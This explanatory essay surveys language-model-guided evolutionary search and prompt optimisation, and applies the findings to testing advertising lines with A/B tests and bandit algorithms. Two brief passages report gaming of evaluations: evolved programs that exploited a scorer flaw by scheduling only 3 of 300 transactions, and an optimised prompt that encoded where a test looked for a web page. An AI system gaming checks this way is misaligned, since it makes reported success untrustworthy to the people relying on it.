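In a search for quantum error-correcting codes, the conventional method scored higher than search with language models. These codes spread information over many quantum bits so that errors in a few of them don't destroy it. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, had language models edit a program that generates candidate codes. The prompt contained the best program so far, the test results and some background on the algebra, and the model replied with a targeted change. A two-second check discarded about 30% of the altered programs.

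The researchers compared this with a genetic algorithm that worked on the same kind of program. It randomly changed numbers and loop limits, and copied, deleted, spliced and reordered blocks of the program. They also tried purely random codes. They scored each method by finding the largest number of protected qubits that any of its codes could hold in each of eight layouts, then adding the eight numbers.

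| Method | Evaluations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Hand-written starting program | 21,962 | 276 |
| Genetic algorithm on the same kind of program | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| One language model, first campaign | 213,216 | 704 |
| Three language models, second campaign | 15,690 | 464 |
| Three language models, third campaign | 49,699 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm beat the best model campaigns by 47% while using a fifteenth as many evaluations as the first campaign. The second campaign used about as many evaluations as the genetic algorithm but scored less than half as high.

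However, the score measures only capacity. A useful code also needs a large distance, which is the smallest number of qubit errors that can corrupt the stored information without detection. The genetic algorithm's codes all had a distance of 2 or less, which is too small to correct even one error. The models' programs also produced codes with distances of 6 and more, including one that protects 16 qubits with a distance of 12. On a measure that combines capacity and distance, the models reached 8.0, or 12.0 counting a code that turned out to be two copies of a known code side by side. Codes from conventional genetic algorithms got no higher than 4.0.

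Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this difference. The budgets were unequal, and the genetic algorithm received no feedback on distance, so nothing steered it towards useful codes. The models received this feedback, but from an estimator that overstated some distances by up to 12 times.

The models' guidance could also lead to poor codes. In the first campaign, the model identified that the highest-capacity code kept two variables separate, and then concentrated the search on codes of that type. This raised the program's score by 40%, the largest single gain of the campaign. Cruz-Benito and colleagues describe the change as a structural insight that random edits to the code could not have produced. But exact calculations later showed that every code of that type in their catalogue had a distance of only 2 or 4. The equivalent in advertising would be a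 new style of headline that gets many clicks but few bookings.

Some researchers use both kinds of mutation. Gurkan and colleagues found that models tend to return to the same few forms when they rewrite a program repeatedly, and random mutation can keep the search moving. In *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design*, Galeta and Sekanina (2026) evolved circuits that multiply numbers slightly inaccurately to take up less space on a chip. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to choose where and how to change a circuit, and alternated it with random mutation so that the search wouldn't stall. For several error limits, their circuits offered a better trade-off between size and accuracy than those in a highly optimised public library. They had trained the transformer on nearly 40,000 circuits from that library,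 which earlier researchers had built through long searches with random mutation. Its guidance therefore came from past blind variation and selection, as Campbell argued all guidance does.

### Editing prompts and rewriting them

Prompt optimisation applies the same kind of search to ordinary language. A program varies the instruction it gives a language model, tests each version on tasks it can score automatically, and keeps the versions that do best. Some methods edit words or phrases, while others ask a model to write a new version. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) combines both approaches. Its program can edit an instruction's words, phrases or sentences, or ask a model to paraphrase or summarise them.

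Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) described an early rewriting method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. A model criticised an instruction using a small batch of examples, then revised the instruction to address the criticism. They reported better results than earlier editing methods and improvements of up to 31% over the starting instruction.

Average gains are much smaller in a newer comparison, *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which tests several methods on seven benchmarks with five language models. GrIPS searches by editing phrases, while GEPA, MIPROv2 and OPRO have a model write new instructions. The paper introduces BudgetAPO.

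| Method | Mean score | Gain over the original instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 58.98 | |
| GrIPS | 59.78 | 0.80 |
| GEPA | 59.93 | 0.95 |
| MIPROv2 | 61.03 | 2.05 |
| OPRO | 61.54 | 2.56 |
| BudgetAPO | 63.52 | 4.54 |

OPRO, which shows the model earlier instructions and their scores, gained about three times as much as phrase editing and beat it on all five models. GEPA was barely better than phrase editing on average and did worse on two of the five models, so having a model write the variants does not guarantee a large advantage. BudgetAPO, which adapts its testing to the noise in the scores, beat OPRO by 2.0 points, slightly more than OPRO's 1.8-point lead over phrase editing. If the testing explains that gain, how a search allocates its evaluations can matter as much as the source of its variants.

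A threefold advantage is much smaller than the gap in the bug-repair experiment. The starting instructions already worked fairly well, scoring 59 on average before any optimisation. Most small edits to a working instruction leave it usable, so phrase editing can improve it one step at a time. GrIPS also moves whole phrases around, which is much less destructive than changing letters at random.

Changes in wording may also be directionless when a model writes them. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) makes this point about methods that only ask for a rewording. The model has no information about what went wrong, so the search gets its direction from selection. The paper treats such rewording as an important baseline. Without it, an experiment that compares random edits with informed rewrites can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of fluent writing.

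*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compares models as variation operators and finds that the better ones act as "local refiners". They often make small improvements on the parent, and reliable improvement matters more than how far a new version departs from it. In the formula for one round, these models do well mainly because their average draft is better, not because they make bolder changes.

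### From programs to advertisements

"Random mutation" does much less damage to code in these experiments than it would to a sentence. Genetic programming usually treats a program as a tree and swaps one complete branch for another that fits, so the result still runs. Swapping an English phrase for another of the same grammatical type can easily produce nonsense, such as "Your brakes have had a hard invoice". The genetic algorithm in the quantum-code study also shuffled and altered about 300 lines of starting code that already contained several sensible strategies. The nearest equivalent in advertising, a program that recombines openings and offers written by a person, could be a serious competitor to a language model.

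The time needed for testing differs even more. A computer can check a four-bit parity program on all 16 possible inputs almost instantly, and the answer is the same every time. The bicycle shop can run ten evaluations a day. At that rate, Rossetti and colleagues' 1,000 equations would take 100 days, the genetic algorithm's 14,000 evaluations would take nearly four years, and the first model campaign's 213,000 would take 58 years. Random mutation depends on fast tests because most of its proposals fail. Because testing on people is slow, it favours language models, provided that their typical draft is good.

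Noisy results reduce language models' advantage over random mutation, because the small, reliable improvements that make a model good at refining programs are the hardest to detect in readers' reactions. A program that passes one more test has definitely improved on that test. But if a careful rewrite raises an advertisement's true click-through rate from 1.40% to 1.45%, a trial with 10,000 views will probably miss the improvement, because chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.12 percentage points.

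The model's knowledge may also be less useful for persuasion. A comment in a program can state what the code should do, and textbooks contain equations similar to the one a search is looking for. A model's training data includes many advertisements, but the text of an advertisement rarely includes how many people clicked on it or bought something, so the model can learn what advertisements usually sound like without learning which ones worked. Even in prompt optimisation, the closest of these tests to persuasion, the reader is a language model trained to follow instructions and scored on how well it does the task, whereas a person can ignore an advertisement.

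The model's ability to make several matching changes at once should carry over better. A fundraising letter, unlike a short headline, has an opening story, a request and a closing line that all depend on one another. If the charity wants a different story, a program that swaps phrases has to change all three parts correctly at the same time, while a model can rewrite them together.

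## What repeated rounds of search add, and how variety is lost

A charity that wants a better fundraising letter can use independent sampling, where it asks a model for fifty fresh drafts, tests them all and keeps the best. With the same number of evaluations, it can instead use evolutionary search, where it asks for ten drafts, picks the best, asks for ten rewrites of it, and continues this way for five rounds in total.

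The better plan depends on how much of a winning letter's advantage its rewrites keep and how much the rewrites differ from one another. The table below shows the expected quality of the final letter, in standard deviations above the model's average fresh draft. It is based on a simple calculation that assumes the tests rank letters perfectly and the charity always rewrites its best letter so far. For comparison, the best of fifty fresh drafts scores 2.25 on average.

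| Share of the winner's lead that rewrites keep | Spread of the rewrites | Best letter after five rounds of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as fresh drafts | 2.25 |
| Half | Same as fresh drafts | about 3.4 |
| All | Same as fresh drafts | 7.7 |
| Half | Half that of fresh drafts | about 2.0 |

If rewrites keep half of the lead, the rounds are well worth running, unless the rewrites are too alike. In that case, the charity would have done better with fifty fresh drafts.

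### Simple methods against an evolutionary system

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, evolves computer programs. It keeps an archive of past programs, chooses parents from it and prompts several language models to edit them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares it with independent sampling and with a method called sequential conditioned sampling. The sequential method has a model write a batch of programs, shows it a random selection of those that ran successfully, and has it write another batch. It uses the programs' scores only at the end, to pick the best one.

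Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential method did so on six. Two problems count towards both totals because all three methods reached the same answer on them. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed either total.

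The sequential method doesn't select winners, so its results can't come from building on them. Seeing working examples apparently helps a model even when it isn't told which ones scored best. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, the sequential method matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, in six. Independent sampling, which gives the model no such examples, did so in only two.

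How people described the problem to the model often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in one of three with a plain description of the problem. On another problem, every method improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further gain almost twenty times as large. The bicycle shop might also gain more from offering a free brake check than from any rewording of "Book your spring bike service today".

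In a further test, noisy scores led every search method to make poor choices. The candidates were programs that call a small language model several times to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The searches scored each candidate on only three passes through the questions, and the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the following year's questions. Majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, fell by about 5% and beat all the programs the searches had chosen. Many of those programs had won because of lucky scores. When the researchers retested the winners ten times each, ShinkaEvolve's program had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in any given run.

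The remedy was to retest the top fifth of candidates before choosing one, which Gideoni and colleagues estimate takes half the resources of testing every candidate thoroughly. With this change and a more robust way of comparing candidates, independent sampling found a program about as good as a ten-way majority vote. Retesting matters even more when a search builds on its winners, because a high score due to luck doesn't carry over to a winner's rewrites.

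*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar comparison using Smith's own system, in which a model writes a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each change to a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA. The resulting program beat a standard tool. Smith then removed parts of the system one at a time, following a preregistered plan, and compared ten versions of the loop with repeated single draws from the same model. Seven failed to beat the draws. The full system did worse than the draws and used seven to eight times as many tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge for a model's use. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. The experiment covers one problem, but it suggests that a model can gain from seeing its previous work without an elaborate procedure.

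### Equal proposals and equal tokens

Evolutionary systems send the model much longer prompts than independent sampling, because each prompt contains the program to improve and part of the archive. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in the logs of 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each proposal from an evolutionary system used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. Independent sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts for the same money.

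With equal token budgets, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23 to 28% in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem. The task there is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

The comparison at equal numbers of proposals is more relevant to a publisher who tests drafts on people, because each draft needs the same number of readers however long its prompt was, and readers are scarcer than tokens. The table gives evolution's best score divided by independent sampling's best score, with the range across the three systems. The last column shows how much independent sampling gained from the last doubling of its samples.

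| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 | 1.37% |
| Sending data between cloud sites cheaply | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 | 0.00% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 | 0.44% |
| Sharing servers between language models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% |
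| Mean of all 15 comparisons | 1.09 | 1.07 | |

Evolution's average lead is similar whether the methods are compared at equal proposals (9%) or equal tokens (7%). In both cases, most of the lead comes from one task.

Evolutionary search can be much faster than independent sampling even when its lead in score is small. On transaction scheduling, the last doubling of independent samples added 0.44%. Even if every further doubling added as much, closing a 2% gap would take more than four doublings, or over twenty times as many samples. On the cloud task, the last doubling still added 3.6%, and at that rate closing a 5% gap would take less than three times as many samples. Oved and colleagues consider the measured leads lower bounds because the evolutionary runs were still improving when the independent samples ran out.

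The size of the lead also depends on the model. Most of these runs used GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three computer-systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% at equal tokens and 31% at equal proposals. Its lead on the cloud task rose from at most 5% to more than 50%. So a publisher can't assume from these tasks that repeated rounds will add little.

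These budgets are also far beyond what an advertiser could test. Each system made 8,000 proposals per task, which would take the bicycle shop more than two years to test. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search of a more realistic size, for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each run had 64 proposals, which would take the shop about a week. The evolutionary runs that started from scratch used 16 of them for initial programs and the other 48 for 12 rounds of four rewrites. At this scale, at least on this task, building on the best programs worked better than sampling new ones independently. The evolutionary runs kept improving throughout, whereas independent sampling gained little after its first few draws.

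### Choosing which draft to build on

A search that builds on earlier drafts has to decide which of them to rewrite. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, compared three rules on circle packing. One always edited the original program, one always edited the best program so far, and ShinkaEvolve's own rule drew parents at random with the weights

weight = s × 1/(1 + N)

where s rises from 0 to 1 with the program's score, passing 0.5 at the median, and N is the number of rewrites it has already had. A top program with s = 0.9 and eight rewrites gets a weight of 0.1. A middling program with s = 0.5 and no rewrites gets 0.5, so the system is five times as likely to try it next.

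Always editing the original gave the worst results. Always editing the best program brought quick gains that then levelled off, while the weighted rule improved results steadily and finished highest. These results support selection by score, but they come from ShinkaEvolve's developers, and the graphs cover only one test problem.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), by contrast, supports always editing the best program. The method generates 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, adopts the best edit if it is at least as good as the current program, and repeats. For the same total number of edits, this did better than repeatedly editing the original program on circle packing and on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but made no difference on a third problem, about sets of whole numbers. Beck and colleagues also tried ways to encourage diversity and combine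 solutions, and judged them all unnecessary.

The number of drafts may explain the disagreement. ShinkaEvolve's main circle-packing run tested 150 programs, while Beck and colleagues' best run used 14 rounds of 512, or more than 7,000. Five hundred rewrites of one parent are likely to include some unusual ones, which makes a second parent less necessary. A publisher who can test ten lines a day is working at a scale much closer to ShinkaEvolve's.

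Both groups agree that building on good drafts beats going back to the original. How long to continue before making a fresh start is less clear. In the companion study *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of proposals between fresh starts and further rounds. With about 800 proposals on the server-sharing task, one evolutionary system did best with four starts of 196 rounds each, and another with 36 starts of 22. On transaction scheduling, a third system gained nothing after 40 rounds. The number of starts also affected how the systems ranked. The system that came last on the cloud task with a single start came first with forty. This is a reason to be cautious about any comparison based on one run per problem, including the one with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems.

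### Learning from why a candidate failed

A score shows how well a draft did but not what was wrong with it. The prompt optimiser GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a record of what happened as well as a score. It tries a prompt on a few tasks and saves the model's answers, its reasoning and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions caused the failures and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

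Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the numbers inside a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 trial runs and scored 38.6%, while reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs and scored 35.9%.

The ratio of 35 to 1 overstates GEPA's advantage. The system scored 36.9% before any training, and reinforcement learning made it slightly worse, so the ratio doesn't compare how quickly two methods produced the same gain. GEPA's full budget on this test was also 3,593 trial runs, because there was no way to tell at run 678 that later runs would find nothing better. Across six benchmarks, GEPA gained 9.6 points on average and reinforcement learning 3.7, although reinforcement learning did clearly better on competition mathematics, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

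GEPA used most of its trial runs to decide which prompts to keep. On the benchmarks where Agrawal and colleagues counted them separately, between 79 and 737 runs produced material for the model to read. Advertisers would probably see a similar split, because a model can study a handful of failures in seconds, but choosing between two good lines requires testing them on thousands of readers.

Detailed feedback can also make a prompt fit too closely to the tasks used to optimise it. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to improve the prompt of a program that carries out tasks on a computer. On the 12 tasks used for optimisation, the success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a wider set of 22 tasks that included those 12, the new prompt scored 54.5% and the original scored 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons for three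 named tasks, one of which gave the exact location where a test looked for a web page. After a second round of optimisation on all 22 tasks, the prompt scored 72.7% and had 195 lines.

The samples are small. With two trials per task, the gap between 54.5% and 56.8% is one trial out of 44. On the ten new tasks, the percentages correspond to 7 passes in 20 trials for the optimised prompt and 10 in 20 for the original. The wording of the prompt is stronger evidence of memorisation than the scores. A competing method did best throughout by rejecting any change that broke a task the program could already do, but the researchers' own company makes that method.

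A campaign could similarly become too closely fitted to the audience it was tested on. If the bicycle shop tests its lines in a frosty week and the ones about ice do well, a model given those results may keep mentioning ice in June.

### What a click leaves out

Much of GEPA's efficiency comes from feedback that explains failures, such as error messages, and clicks don't provide this. The shop knows that 140 of 10,000 people clicked on the line about brakes, but not what appealed to them or why the other 9,860 scrolled past. It can only partly replace the missing explanations.

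A search can show the model many lines with their results and let it look for patterns. Scores alone can be enough for this. In the tight-budget comparison of prompt optimisers, OPRO gained more from past scores than GEPA did from written feedback. An evolutionary search can also keep selecting by score even if no one understands why a draft won.

The shop can also break the clicks down by type of reader. If the line about brakes did well with commuters and badly with parents, the model can use that difference when it writes new versions. Smith thinks that results for each case may have helped the DNA search more than anything else. The search stalled while a fault was deleting those results and recovered after Smith restored them. But Smith also replaced the test data and rewrote the prompt at about the same time, so we can't tell how much the restored results contributed to the recovery.

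People can give their reasons directly in replies, comments or a short survey. Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA can use written explanations from human graders the same way it uses error messages. Twenty readers saying that "free check" sounded like a trick would be more useful to the model than another thousand views. But readers who volunteer an explanation may not be typical, and people often don't know why they clicked.

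Without such evidence, a model asked why a line won will still give a plausible answer. Models sometimes misdescribe even formulas they have just written, and readers' motives are much harder to check, so the model's explanation is more useful as a hypothesis to test. The line about brakes may have won because it raised a worry about safety, because it mentioned winter, or because it didn't ask anyone to book. The model can write a line for each possibility, such as "Your chain has had a hard winter" or "Are your brakes safe?", and the next round can show which idea works again. The shop has to use views to get the kind of information that a programmer gets directly from an error message.

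### Three hundred rewrites without selection

Repeated rewriting can also reduce the variety in a search. To study this without selection, Gurkan and colleagues had a model rewrite a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, whether or not it was an improvement. They ran 150 of these chains, using 50 differently worded prompts with each of three starting programs, and another 150 chains with random mutation.

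For each chain, they counted the distinct programs and the distinct structures. Two programs share a structure if they differ only in details, such as whether they turn left or right. Similarly, the lines "Your brakes have had a hard winter" and "Your tyres have had a long summer" are different but share a structure.

Random mutation visited 143 structures on average in 300 edits, while the median model chain visited about 10 and 87% of model chains visited fewer than 20. Most chains produced new programs for the first 50 to 100 edits and then mainly revisited old ones, and some ended up alternating between two programs.

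The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Chains averaged 140 structures, about as many as random mutation, when the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", but only 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation". Gurkan and colleagues could not predict these differences from the wording, because prompts that meant nearly the same thing often gave very different results.

Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one structure in its least varied chain. GPT-5 Mini produced as many as 225, well above random mutation, with its reasoning mode on, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. Reasoning also increased variety in the other model that the researchers tested with and without it. Convergence clearly isn't inevitable, but the ranking of models is uncertain because the researchers ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt.

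The programs were written in a tiny language invented for the purpose, so the figures won't carry over directly to English. Similar things happen in prose, according to the research that Gurkan and colleagues review. Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of language models, as in a game of telephone, and found that toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved towards stable values. They estimated the strength of this pull by comparing each text's starting value with its final one. The pull is strong if texts that start out very different end up nearly the same. Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested GEPA's prompts) had models paraphrase a text repeatedly, and often found that the wording settled into two alternating versions.

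After enough rewrites, an angry draft of a fundraising letter and a restrained one would drift towards the same tone. Selection can counter the drift if readers prefer one of the original tones, but part of each round's gain then only reverses the change in tone that rewriting caused.

Lack of variety also wastes tests. If the quality of any two drafts in a batch has a correlation of ρ, the best draft's expected lead over the average is

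cσ√(1 − ρ)

where σ is the spread that unrelated drafts would have and c is the factor for the batch size, as before. With a correlation of 0.75, the lead for ten drafts falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.77, which is less than three unrelated drafts would give. A publisher who tests ten such drafts pays for ten and gets the benefit of fewer than three.

Selection can make the loss of variety worse, because copies of a winner crowd out other candidates. In Oved and colleagues' worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all exploited the same flaw in the scoring program, which did not detect that they had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. More than a third of all the candidates in that run had the same score, which left the search with little else to build on.

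### Keeping the drafts different

The most common remedy for lost variety is to keep an archive of good drafts, so that the search can return to an older one when the current best stops improving. GEPA keeps every prompt that is the best on at least one task, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and it more often builds on prompts that lead on many tasks. On four benchmarks this gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four. An advertiser could similarly keep the best line for each group of readers, such as commuters, even if that line does poorly overall.

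Novelty filters discard drafts that are too similar to earlier ones before anyone tests them. Each discarded duplicate would save the bicycle shop 10,000 views. ShinkaEvolve turns each program into a list of numbers representing its content and compares it with the lists for earlier programs. If the similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. On circle packing, Lange and colleagues report a substantial gain from the numerical filter and only a marginal one from adding the model's judgement.

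Using several models helps if they tend to produce different outputs. ShinkaEvolve did somewhat better on circle packing with a fixed mixture of models than with one, and better again when it learned during the search which models were producing improvements. A publisher can also look for a prompt that keeps the drafts varied. Gurkan and colleagues suggest comparing prompts beforehand by running chains without selection, which again needs no readers.

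Beck and colleagues' results are evidence against the need for such complex search methods, as are the simple methods that kept up with ShinkaEvolve on the nine mathematical problems. But Beck and colleagues could easily run thousands of tests, and independent sampling produces variety because each draft starts afresh. A campaign with only a few dozen tests can imitate this by reserving part of each round for new drafts, generated without showing the model the current winner.

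Filters that compare wording can miss persuasive messages that make the same appeal in different words. They would catch "Your brakes have had a hard winter" and "Winter was rough on your brakes" as duplicates, but "Is your child's helmet still safe?" would pass as new even though it plays on the same fear. If readers are tired of being frightened, the brake and helmet messages will fail for the same reason, and the shop will have paid for a second test without learning anything new.

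## How much human reactions can teach in one round

Readers' reactions determine which lines survive, but each reader gives very little evidence. At a click-through rate of 3%, 97 of every 100 people who see an advertisement do nothing, and the three who click might also have clicked on a different line. So a publisher needs a large audience to compare even two lines.

### Telling two lines apart

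Suppose two lines get n views each and have true click-through rates close to p. Chance makes each measured rate vary around the true one with variance p(1−p)/n, so the difference between the two has a standard error of √(2p(1−p)/n). The usual test declares a winner if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. To pass this test 80% of the time, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

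n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

views for each line. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe the general version, which replaces p(1−p) with the variance of whatever the test measures, as a widely adopted rule of thumb in universities and industry.

| Comparison | Audience needed for each variant |
|---|---|
| 1.0% or 1.4% click | 12,000 views |
| 3.1% or 3.3% click | 124,000 views |
| 1.40% or 1.45% click | 900,000 views |
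| 50% or 52% agree | 10,000 respondents |

The bicycle shop's test, with 10,000 views per line, was almost large enough to distinguish the original line from the one about brakes. But the shop would need all of its traffic for 18 days to distinguish 1.40% from 1.45%, because halving the difference quadruples the number of views required.

Small differences are normal in online testing. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, report that across thousands of experiments, changes to Microsoft's search engine Bing rarely had an effect above 0.3%. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search results over a year and a half raised conversions by 6% in total. These percentages are relative, so a 2% improvement on a click-through rate of 7.19% raises it only to 7.33%, and detecting that change requires about 516,000 users per version. Differences between headlines are probably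 larger, because a new headline changes more of what a reader sees than a new button does.

The formula also sets a higher standard than most publishers need. With 10,000 views each, a twelfth of what the formula requires, a line with a true rate of 3.3% will outscore one with 3.1% about 79% of the time. That is too uncertain for a scientific finding, but it is useful to a publisher who has to run one of the lines anyway.

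### Dividing a million views

A publisher with a language model can have a thousand lines by lunchtime, but the audience doesn't grow with the number of lines. Suppose a campaign has a million views to divide equally among its lines, whose true click-through rates average 3.2% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The measured rates vary more than the true ones because they also contain chance error. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from real differences:

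R = σ²/(σ² + p(1−p)/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates and m is the number of views per line. In this example, a line needs about 14,000 views for R to reach one half.

The highest of n measured rates exceeds the average by c√(σ² + p(1−p)/m), where c is again the factor for the batch size. On average, a fraction R of that lead is real, where R is the reliability. The winner's expected true lead is therefore cσ√R, which is the gain from a perfect test, cσ, multiplied by the square root of the reliability. All gains below are in percentage points.

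| Lines tested | Views per line | Reliability | Gain with a perfect test | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 25,000 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 1.87 | 0.13 |

The gain is largest at around 40 lines. A publisher who tests 1,000 lines gets half as much, even if the extra 960 are free. Ten times the audience would raise the best possible gain only from 0.26 points to about 0.36. A writer whose lines are 0.1 points better on average would achieve the same improvement with no extra views.

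### Why winners disappoint

In the test of 100 lines, the winner's measured rate is about 3.8%, but its true rate is about 3.4%. In the test of 1,000, the winner's measured rate is 5.1% and its true rate is 3.3%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A line that comes first has usually been lucky as well as good, so its measured rate overstates how good it is. A marketer who sees the rate drop the following week may wrongly conclude that readers have tired of the line.

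*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) discusses an extreme case from a website that publishes successful tests. Of 82 visitors who saw the old version of a page, 3 did what the page's owner wanted, compared with 12 of the 75 who saw the new version. The website reported a statistically significant improvement of 337%. But Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had worked on tens of thousands of tests at large companies and had never seen an improvement anywhere near that size.

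They calculate that a test this small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement. Suppose a company runs 300 such tests and a third of its new versions are truly better, which is the highest published success rate they collected. Of the 100 real improvements, 3 would win, and 5 of the 200 useless changes would win by chance, so about 63% of the winners would be false. If the tests were large enough to detect 80% of real improvements, only 6% of the winners would be false.

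The quality of the writing also affects how far a publisher can trust a win. If only one new version in ten is better than the old one, 22% of the winners are false positives even in these larger tests. The same test result is therefore more credible when a larger share of the model's changes are improvements.

*Power Analysis is Essential* shows how far an apparent effect can shrink in replication. In 2023, the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a test with 919 visits in which changing a website's square elements to rounded ones raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about 2 to 3 million users each and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

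A large number of views doesn't make a comparison fair if the two versions reach different people. The journal article also compared square and rounded advertisements on Google Ads, which aims each advertisement at the users most likely to click on it. A version can then win because the platform showed it to people who were more likely to click. One sign of a problem was that the square version got 56% of the nearly 149,000 views instead of the planned half, which would almost never happen by chance.

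### Shifting views during the test

An equal split wastes views on lines that are clearly losing. A bandit algorithm shifts views towards the leading lines while the test is still running. In a common version called Thompson sampling, the program randomly draws a plausible click-through rate for each line from the range that fits its results so far, then shows the reader the line with the highest draw. The program soon rarely shows a line that has had many views and few clicks, but it still sometimes shows a line with few views because that line's range is wide.

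A simpler, two-stage version shows roughly how many views this saves. The publisher gives 100 lines 5,000 views each, keeps the ten leaders and divides the other 500,000 views among those ten. The final winner's true lead is about 0.31 points, compared with 0.24 for an equal split. An equal split among the same 100 lines would need almost three million views to do as well. Gideoni and colleagues dealt with noisy scores by retesting the leading programs, which works for the same reason.

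Bandit algorithms have drawbacks too. If commuters read in the morning and parents read in the evening, a line shown mostly in the evening may look better or worse only because of who was reading. The algorithm also needs quick results, since a bookshop that learns about sales a month later can't use them to redirect this afternoon's views. The winner's measured rate still tends to be too high, although the extra views in the second stage reduce the error.

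### How many bits a choice supplies

Information theory measures how far a choice narrows the possibilities in bits, each of which halves them. A perfect choice among n lines gives at most log₂(n) bits, which is 3 bits for eight lines and about 10 for a thousand. The limit exists because picking the best of n lines can make any particular line at most n times as likely to result as it would be if only one were written. Each tenfold increase in the number of lines therefore raises the limit by only about 3.3 bits.

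By this measure, selection builds text slowly. Specifying a line of forty letters and spaces takes about 190 bits. If a program starts from random typing and the publisher always correctly picks the best of ten lines in each round, reaching one particular line takes at least 57 rounds. Noise slows this further. In the million-view example, the clicks contain at most about 52 bits of information about the quality of all the lines together, or one bit for every 19,000 views, and much of that information is about lines that lose.

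Biologists have argued since the 1960s over whether a similar limit applies to natural selection. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends his 1995 result that the useful information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour can grow over the long term by at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per pair of parents. If each pair has 16 offspring, of which two survive on average, the limit is 3 bits, the same as for choosing one line out of eight.

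In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer. His model genome had G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness was the number of good ones. When parents mixed their genes and only the fitter half of the offspring survived, the population could gain around √G bits per generation, compared with only about one bit when all variation came from mutation. The larger gain arises because fitness varies by about √G between individuals, so removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount.

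An argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky failed for a related reason. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* describes his 2007 attempt to use Worden's limit to show that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. Computer simulations did not support this bound. He had assumed that each death removes one harmful mutation, but an individual with many harmful mutations is more likely to die, and its death removes all of them at once.

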